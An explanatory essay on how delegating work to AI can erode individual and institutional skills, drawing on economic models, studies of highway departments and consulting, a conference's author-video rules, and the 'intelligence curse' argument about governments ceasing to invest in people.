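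Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 and she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5. If she delegates 30% of her tasks, practice adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 inside the first bracket and disuse takes away 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. Her skill rises above the AI's, so she delegates less and improves further. If she delegates 40%, practice adds 0.30 and disuse takes away 0.40. Her skill falls below the AI's, so she delegates more and gets even worse.

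| Share she delegates at first | Long-run skill if the share never changes | Long-run skill if she adjusts it to her results |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.43 | 0 |

If she never changed the share of tasks she delegates, a small difference in that share would make a small difference to her skill. The two extreme outcomes appear because she sensibly adjusts the share in response to her results. In this example, the dividing line between them is one-third of her tasks. If she and the AI both had a skill of 0.8, the line would be only 11%, because she would have to do more of the tasks herself to offset forgetting. In general, Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. A beginner also reaches that outcome at a lower level of delegation than an expert.

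They tried several changes to the model and found that the two outcomes usually remained. In one version, people can learn by studying the AI's work. If they learn this way as fast as they forget, those who end up delegating everything keep half the AI's skill instead of none. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a similar model in which the split between the two outcomes disappears if people keep enough practice while they work with AI.

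The equations predict this split, but no study has yet observed it in people, and one of the equations' assumptions is doubtful. The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ makes learning extremely slow when skill is close to zero, so in the model someone who has lost a skill can hardly get it back. But beginners often learn quickly, and people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Park and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model and conclude that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The Norwegian doctors' results don't support such a drastic conclusion, though each doctor had used the software for only about a hundred examinations or more.

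The model is most useful as a guide to what to measure. Huang and Vishnoi propose occasionally giving people randomly chosen tasks without AI and tracking their scores and how much they delegate. If the model is right, these measures should diverge between people who start on different sides of the line. If everyone settles at a similar level, the feedback between skill and reliance is weaker than the model implies.

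### Why a firm might pay for practice

People at work don't always choose how much to delegate. Their employer often decides, and it may want them to stay practised in case the AI fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model an employer's decision over two periods. An AI system works with probability $1-\pi$ and then produces output $\alpha$. A worker alone produces $s$, her skill, which is lower. The firm chooses how much to involve her, $h$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Output is then

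$$\alpha + \delta h(s-\alpha) \ \text{ if the AI works}, \qquad s \ \text{ if it fails}$$

where $\delta$ measures how much her involvement affects the result. Because she is worse than the AI, involving her costs the firm some output today. But it also affects her skill in the next period:

$$s_2 = s_1 + (1-\pi)\,[h(\phi\pi+\gamma)-\gamma]\,(\alpha-s_1)$$

Here $\gamma$ is how fast she loses skill when the AI does the work, and $\phi$ is how fast she learns by being involved. Her skill holds steady when $h = \gamma/(\phi\pi+\gamma)$. Singh and colleagues illustrate the model with $\gamma$ at 0.3 and $\phi$ at 0.5. With those values, the firm must set $h$ at 0.60 to keep her skill from falling if the AI fails 40% of the time, at 0.86 if it fails 10% of the time, and at 0.98 if it fails 1% of the time. Failures give her practice, so the firm must put more effort into keeping her ready when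 the AI is more reliable.

A more reliable AI also gives the firm less reason to make that effort, because it will need her less often. The firm aims for a target skill, $s^*$, at which the cost of a little more skill just equals its value:

$$W'(s^*) = V\pi_2 - \frac{V\delta}{\beta(\phi\pi_1+\gamma)}$$

The left side is the extra pay a slightly more skilled worker earns. On the right, $V$ is the value of a full load of work done correctly, so $V\pi_2$ is the value her extra skill adds when the AI fails in the second period. The last term is the output the firm gives up in the first period to build that skill, where $\beta$ is the weight the firm puts on future profit.

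In Singh and colleagues' illustration, the AI's output is 0.5 in the first period and the firm expects it to fail 35% of the time in the second, which gives a target skill of about 0.25. If the firm expected failures 30% of the time, the target would drop to about 0.08. At 10%, it wouldn't be worth keeping anyone practised. The AI's performance when it works doesn't affect the target, because the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI fails.

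In this version of the model, the firm puts most effort into its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to the target. When workers can move to a rival that pays the same wages, they prefer the job that teaches them more, so a firm can attract good ones by letting them do more of the work. It concentrates instead on workers nearly as good as the AI, who have the most to gain from a little more skill. But a firm loses its investment when a worker it has trained leaves, so if workers care only a little about learning, it trains them less than it would if they couldn't leave.

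In the model, workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, which is hard to believe of anyone who has stopped practising. But the model does show why an employer may care too little about practice for the worker's own good. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains a related problem, which Caosun and Aral call the "augmentation trap". A worker can end up worse off over her lifetime than if AI had never existed, because whoever decides how much she uses it looks less far ahead than she does, or ignores what her skill would be worth to her elsewhere.

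Some employers have staff do part of the work themselves. Singh and colleagues report that the oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before using AI on it. Park and colleagues simulated a stricter rule, under which people do one task in five without AI. With a highly capable AI, this raised people's long-run skill only from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing two tasks in five without AI raised it only to 0.53.

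### What people do with the freed time

The argument for trade can also be made about individuals. An accountant who no longer adds up columns can spend the time learning tax law.

Park and colleagues tested the argument by giving the people in their model two skills and a fixed amount of time. When AI took over the first skill and people did nothing with the saved time, the first skill collapsed and the second did not change. When they put all the saved time into the second skill, their average ability ended slightly higher than it would have been without AI. But when AI was good at both skills, people lost both, however they divided their time. Park and colleagues conclude that moving to other skills only delays the loss.

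That conclusion is close to the model's assumptions. People in the model delegate more whenever AI is better than they are, and there is no third skill to move to. Real people have many more options, and they still play chess and bake bread even though machines do both well. They also learn new skills that AI creates, such as judging which of its answers to trust. The model does show a real limit, though. An accountant gains from moving to tax law only if AI isn't about to take that over too, and if tax law takes her five years to learn, she has to guess how good AI will be by then.

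The experiments each measured one skill and ended soon after, so they can't show whether people use the time they save to learn. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years and test them on several skills, including some they took up after they began to delegate.

### When lost skill matters

If AI stays available and keeps improving, many lost skills won't matter much. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.5 ends up doing much worse work than if she had never used it, because she would eventually have reached a skill of 1. With an AI at 0.95, she loses her skill just as completely, but her work is almost perfect. Like a country whose imported cloth gets cheaper every year, she becomes dependent more easily as the AI improves, but the dependence does less harm to her work as long as the AI keeps working.

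A worker's skill still matters when the AI fails. Suppose an AI system runs a factory, and after a breakdown a practised engineer can restart production in one hour and an unpractised one in ten. If each lost hour costs $1,000, practice saves $9,000 per breakdown. Keeping the engineer practised costs $50 a day, which is worth paying if the system breaks down every 100 days ($5,000 per breakdown) but not if it breaks down every 1,000 days ($50,000 per breakdown). If a lost hour costs $100,000, as it might at a power station, practice saves $900,000 per breakdown and is worth paying for in both cases. By making breakdowns rarer, better AI weakens the case for keeping most skills in reserve, but not those needed in rare disasters.

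People may also need their skills every day if they have to check what AI produces. Singh and colleagues report that AI now writes about three-quarters of Google's new code and that engineers approve it. Engineers need to understand code to notice mistakes in it, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost the most skill in finding errors. But a human check doesn't always help. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors were skilled but often failed to use the better answer GPT-4 gave them. A checker is useful only if she can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, and that gets harder as its mistakes become rarer and subtler.

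Some skills matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though hardly anyone needs to work out fractions by hand. An adult who already knows algebra loses little by forgetting fractions. Letting children delegate a basic skill is therefore riskier than letting professionals delegate a routine one, even if both get equally good answers.

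The same is true of beginners at work. An experienced programmer who delegates for a few years can probably still recognise a bad program, and if her skill has faded she knows what to practise. A colleague who has delegated since his first day may not know which skills he lacks. Their work could be equally good for years, and the difference might not show until they had to fix something the AI had got wrong.

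## What happens to institutions that delegate to AI?

Unlike a person, a ministry or a company can lose an ability when its best people leave and get it back by hiring somebody. So the experiments on doctors and programmers are only a partial guide to what happens when an institution delegates work to AI.

People who worry about institutions that delegate to AI make two separate claims. One is that these institutions will lose the ability to do their own work, or even to check it. The other is that governments and firms will stop investing in people because their income will come from AI instead. Either could be true without the other. A roads department could lose the ability to plan roads while the government still badly wanted educated workers, and a government could neglect its citizens while its departments ran well.

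### Highway departments and hospitals that hire consultants

Public bodies have handed work to outside firms for decades, and road building gives the best evidence on how this affects them. In American states, the highway department plans each road project, private companies bid to build it, and the lowest bid usually wins. The department can draw up the plans itself or hire consultants.

Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed officials and road builders across the 50 states and compared their answers with what each state paid to resurface roads. States with one standard deviation more highway staff per person paid 16% less. States where respondents reported consultant costs one standard deviation higher paid almost 20% more, or about $70,000 per lane-mile.

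Bad plans probably explain part of the difference. If a plan doesn't specify how much old asphalt must be removed, a builder will bid high to cover the risk. If the plan is wrong, the department has to renegotiate with a company that already has the job. Costs were about $25,000 per lane-mile higher for each extra change people expected during a project, and many builders blamed poor plans by consultants. But these are correlations. A state may hire consultants because its roads are difficult or because it can't recruit engineers, and people in expensive states may be more likely to blame consultants.

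*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) provides better evidence by linking California highway projects to the engineers who ran them. When an extra 1% of a district's engineers retired, projects starting that year cost 4.3% more on average and took 12 days longer. Many engineers leave soon after they qualify for a pension at 50, so they were probably not leaving because costs were about to rise. The median project's cost rose only about half as much, an increase that could have been due to chance, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the effect.

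The researchers also rated engineers by how much more they earned than others with the same job title, since pay follows a rigid scale that rewards experience and performance. Projects cost 14% less when the head's rating was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. Having a better engineer supervise construction reduced total costs only if the project's head was good too, presumably because the expensive decisions had already been made. If institutions let AI do the work and have a person check it at the end, even a good checker may be able to do little about a bad plan.

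This evidence shows that an institution that buys most of its work from others still needs experienced people to buy it well. It doesn't establish that hiring consultants caused the shortage of engineers, because departments also lost staff to tight budgets and to private firms that paid more.

Evidence from the British health service is weaker. RCNi's *Management consultants ‘more likely to create inefficiencies for trusts’* describes a study of 120 English hospital trusts between 2009 and 2013. The trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year each on management consultants, and those that spent more tended to be less efficient, though this may be because struggling hospitals call in more consultants. According to Warwick Business School, the efficiency loss was only £10,600 a year for the average trust, far less than the fees. A minority of trusts improved. The University of Bristol's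 *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* adds that the consultants made no significant difference to patients' experience. The university's *Research finds NHS’ use of management consultants is a harmful habit* describes a follow-up in which the researchers argued that using consultants creates demand for more of them.

AI could create more dependence than consultants do, because it is much cheaper. A hospital that pays £1.2 million a year for advice has a reason to ask for less of it. Consulting firms also train their own junior staff, so when a highway department hires consultants to plan its roads, somebody in the country is still learning to do it, which may not be true if AI plans them.

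### Who will check the work in twenty years

Institutions mostly get their experts by hiring beginners, giving them the simplest work and promoting the good ones. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that large companies will first respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, because that saves money without firing anyone, and that AI will replace people at higher and higher levels as it improves.

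Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call one result of delegating work to AI the "Missing Junior Loop". Suppose an office hires two engineers a year. Each spends ten years as a junior and ten as a senior, so the office has 20 juniors and 20 seniors. Then it stops hiring because AI can do the juniors' work.

| Years after the last hire | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
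| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

For ten years the office has as many seniors as ever and a smaller wage bill. If it notices the first shortage in year 11 and starts hiring juniors again, they will become seniors in year 21, a year after the last of the old ones has left. It could hire seniors from elsewhere, but only if other offices have kept training them, and each office would rather let the others pay for the training.

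The shortage matters most if people still have to check what AI produces. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI is reducing the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes human time and experience. Suppose one in 100 AI-written plans has a hidden fault that would cost $500,000, and an engineer can catch it by checking each plan for $1,000. An unchecked plan then carries an expected loss of $5,000, so the check is worth paying for. But a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss expects to lose just $500 per plan, so it saves money by skipping the check. The company could use another AI system to check the plans, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may miss the same faults.

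They also expect AI to help train beginners by giving them realistic practice. An engineer who handles five contracts a year might learn faster from 100 simulated ones, much as pilots learn in simulators. And if AI can reliably do the seniors' work by year 20, the office that has no seniors left may not need them.

These are models and forecasts. There is much less evidence about AI's effects on institutions than on individuals. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) collected 8,589 scenarios about AI agents at work and found that the erosion of workers' abilities made up 21.3% of the risks. But a language model wrote all but 233 of the scenarios, and although workers found a sample of them plausible, that doesn't tell us how often such things happen.

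A fall in junior hiring wouldn't settle whether delegating to AI erodes an institution's capacity, since firms also hire fewer beginners when business is bad or borrowing is expensive. It would be more useful to test what staff in their fifth year can do without AI and compare them with people who reached their fifth year before it arrived.

### A conference that makes authors explain their papers

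The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed the rules for its 2027 meeting to protect human understanding. AI has recently solved important problems in the field. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons for the change. Authors can now produce a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The organisers feared that they would receive too many papers to discuss properly, and that speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

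STOC therefore limits each author to five papers and requires a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining each paper. Its *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and forbid an AI-generated presentation, though AI can help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

Authors may still use AI for the research, including the proofs, as long as they disclose it, but they are supposed to understand the proofs themselves. This is a sensible compromise for a conference, where people come to learn from each other. However, following a proof is easier than finding one, and a field whose members could explain every new result but discover none would have lost an important ability. The requirement doesn't guarantee understanding either, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and nobody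 can interrupt a video to ask a question.

STOC's ability to judge papers is also under strain. The conference lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Reviewers may use AI, which could help the conference handle the increase or leave fewer people reading the papers closely. STOC describes the rules as experiments, and it is too early to say whether the rules work because the conference will announce its decisions on papers in February 2027.

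### The argument that people will stop being worth investing in

Drago and Laine's main argument concerns motives. They call it the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, and it goes roughly like this:

1. States and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their power.
2. AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people can.
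3. Governments will then get most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and little from workers.
4. Schools and other spending on ordinary people will no longer pay for themselves, and states that keep spending will fall behind rivals that put the money into AI.
5. People without valuable work will have too little power to make governments look after them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about states. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It cites Beblawi's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as an example of governments that need their people less and so can ignore them more. Oil-rich rulers still need police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their cousins. AI could reduce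 governments' dependence on their people further by replacing those police with automated forces that may not refuse.

They add that the damage could start before AI takes over the work. A student who expects AI to take over accounting in five years may decide not to study it, and a firm that expects the same may decide not to train accountants. The country could then run short of accountants even if that expectation turned out to be wrong.

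The weakest part of the argument is its claim that governments spend on people mainly for a return. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never repay it in taxes, largely because pensioners vote, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. So much depends on whether elections would still influence what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue as a formality while politicians relied on AI for advice and AI systems carried out most of the law.

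Few countries would get rich from taxing AI, either. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But a country whose workers lose their jobs to a foreign company's AI could lose income tax revenue without gaining much corporate tax, which would make it more like a country whose factories had closed than one that had found oil.

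### What happens to wages and taxes

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. He finds that all the work essential to growth would eventually be automated, because otherwise the fixed number of people would be the only limit on growth. People might keep some less essential work, such as hospitality or the arts.

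People would still earn something, because computing power is limited and each worker frees some of it for other uses. If it takes 10 units of computing power to do an accountant's job, and each unit could produce $5,000 worth of something else, she can earn $50,000. In the simplest version of the model, output in the long run is

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and $A$ is what each unit of computing power produces. Workers' share of income is then $H/(Q+H)$, which falls towards zero as $Q$ grows. Suppose that $H$ is 100, $A$ is 1 and the government taxes all income at 30%.

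| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Wages as a share of output | Tax from wages | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 30 | 3,000 |

Workers' share of income collapses, but Restrepo shows that their total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Otherwise, a group of workers could produce more by setting up a zone without AI and working in the old way. This result requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If data centres also bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone might not be able to afford either. Some workers could also lose a great deal even if total wages rose.

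The fall in workers' share might also take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain at least 10¹⁶. On those figures, eight billion brains can do about 80,000 times as many calculations as all the world's computers. But a computer may need far fewer calculations than a brain to do the same job.

The table helps to test the intelligence curse. Suppose a training scheme costs the government 2 and raises wages by 10. It brings in 3 in extra tax in every row, so it always pays for itself, but that 3 is 5% of the government's revenue in the first row and only 0.1% in the last. So when people's share of income falls, the government has less need to invest in them, but the investment is still a good one. It would become a bad one only if something else changed, for example if training stopped raising wages or the government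 could earn more by spending the money on computers.

### How far the comparison with oil goes

The research on oil supports only part of the analogy. Natural resources don't reliably slow growth, though governments seem to get less done with money they didn't have to raise. The effects vary widely between countries with similar incomes from oil. Drago and Laine themselves compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

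The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which can lead a ruler to buy support with public services. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw those services once the threat has passed, and that AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it begins.

Norway is the obvious counterexample to the resource curse. Drago and Laine answer that it had a stable democracy and an honest, capable bureaucracy before it found oil, and that few countries are in that position. They are right, but this means the curse depends on a country's institutions. If established democracies can resist it, the analogy is less alarming for countries that already have a working tax system and free elections, and more alarming for dictatorships.

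Their other replies are stronger. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and let more of its people work in them. AI doesn't run out, keeps improving, and could replace the officials and soldiers whom oil states still have to employ. Norway gets about 70% of its government revenue from sources other than oil, so it still depends on citizens who work. Its experience shows that a democracy can handle a large income from oil, but not how a democracy would treat its people if hardly anyone's work mattered.

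Another, more hopeful difference between AI and oil is that people can copy a model once its owner has published it. If many people and small firms could run good models of their own, a few companies or rulers would find it harder to control the income from AI. Large data centres would still be expensive, so this would limit the concentration of power rather than prevent it.

### Where there is little capacity to lose

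Institutions in many poor states have hardly any skilled people who could lose practice by delegating to AI, so the case against delegation is weaker there. In Uganda, a foreign charity did harm in villages where it hired away the government's health worker, but it saved many lives in villages that had none. By the same reasoning, accounting software could do a lot of good in a country like Burundi in 1990, when the public sector had one qualified accountant.

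Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) lists ways AI could help officials collect taxes, detect fraud and monitor land by satellite, and help health workers diagnose tuberculosis in places that have no specialist. But the report argues that such tools need a working institution and don't create one. A system that finds tax evaders achieves nothing if the president protects them. A ministry may also buy such a system mainly to look modern, which is another case of mimicry.

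A tool can also improve people's lives without making a country more productive. Rethink Priorities gives the example of mobile money in East Africa, which reduced poverty and helped families through bad times. The evidence that it raised overall productivity is much weaker.

AI could strengthen a country's tax office, but some governments will use it for worse purposes, which could include strengthening the secret police. If surveillance becomes cheaper than providing clinics, a ruler can stay in power without providing them. AI also increases demand for minerals from countries with weak institutions, such as cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so it could bring some of these countries an ordinary resource curse.

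Even in a well-meaning government, a service that depends on AI isn't quite the state's own capacity if a foreign company can switch the AI off. A ministry that runs its own copy of a model, with staff who can maintain it, is in a better position. It resembles a factory that owns its machines and employs a mechanic, while a ministry that rents access is more like a clinic whose foreign doctors could go home. Both would usually be better off than a ministry without AI.

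### Remedies that worked for countries

The best-tested remedy is to keep experienced people. Liscow and colleagues estimate that experienced Californian engineers save the state about $6 for every $1 they cost. The average project head earns $154,000 a year in pay and benefits, while senior engineers in private firms earn $210,000 to $380,000. A project head who is one standard deviation better saves about $749,000 a year, so the state could match private pay and still save money. These engineers ran projects themselves, and there is no evidence that an institution would get the same benefit from experts who only approved AI's work. Mauritius got more from foreign advisers than many countries did because its officials worked alongside them.

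An institution can also schedule some work to be done without AI. A tax office might process one week's returns by hand each year, as hospitals test their backup generators. This would give staff some practice, though perhaps not enough to keep all their skills. It would also show managers what the office could still do without AI, which is hard to learn otherwise before a real failure. Nobody seems to have tested this on whole institutions. Firms will probably do too little on their own, so a regulator may have to require it where a failure would harm the public.

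Plans for ending aid have a mixed record. South Korea and Taiwan reformed while the United States was winding down its aid and they could see that it would end. But a deadline helps only if governments believe it, and many expected donors to rescue them. Governments also struggle to take over aid programmes that never appeared in their budgets. To avoid the same problem, an institution that delegates to AI could keep a list of the tasks it has handed over, store its records in a form that other systems can read, and name the people who would take over each task. A second supplier would protect the service if one company raised its prices or shut down, but it wouldn't preserve anyone's skills. If an institution might have to manage without any AI, its staff also need to practise doing the tasks themselves.

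These steps protect the ability to do and check work. They would do little about a government that no longer needed its citizens, which is a problem of money and power. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from AI's profits, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. (The paper supports this by stating that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not a reliable description of either country.)

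The case for agreeing on rules early is better than the evidence given for it. Norway's spending rule has lasted because Norway had strong institutions before the oil money came, while Nigeria's governors soon gained access to the savings. Rules for AI revenue are likewise more likely to last if voters agree on them while most people still work and pay taxes.

How the money reaches the government may also matter. Colombian towns did more with property taxes than with oil royalties, perhaps because residents who had just paid a bigger tax bill were watching how the mayor spent the money. A government could try to copy this by paying AI revenue directly to its citizens and then taxing their incomes to fund itself. It would get some of the money back, but it would have to keep a working tax office and ask citizens for their share every year. Drago and Laine would object that a country that gave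 away so much revenue could fall behind rivals that spent theirs on AI, and no government can remove that pressure alone.
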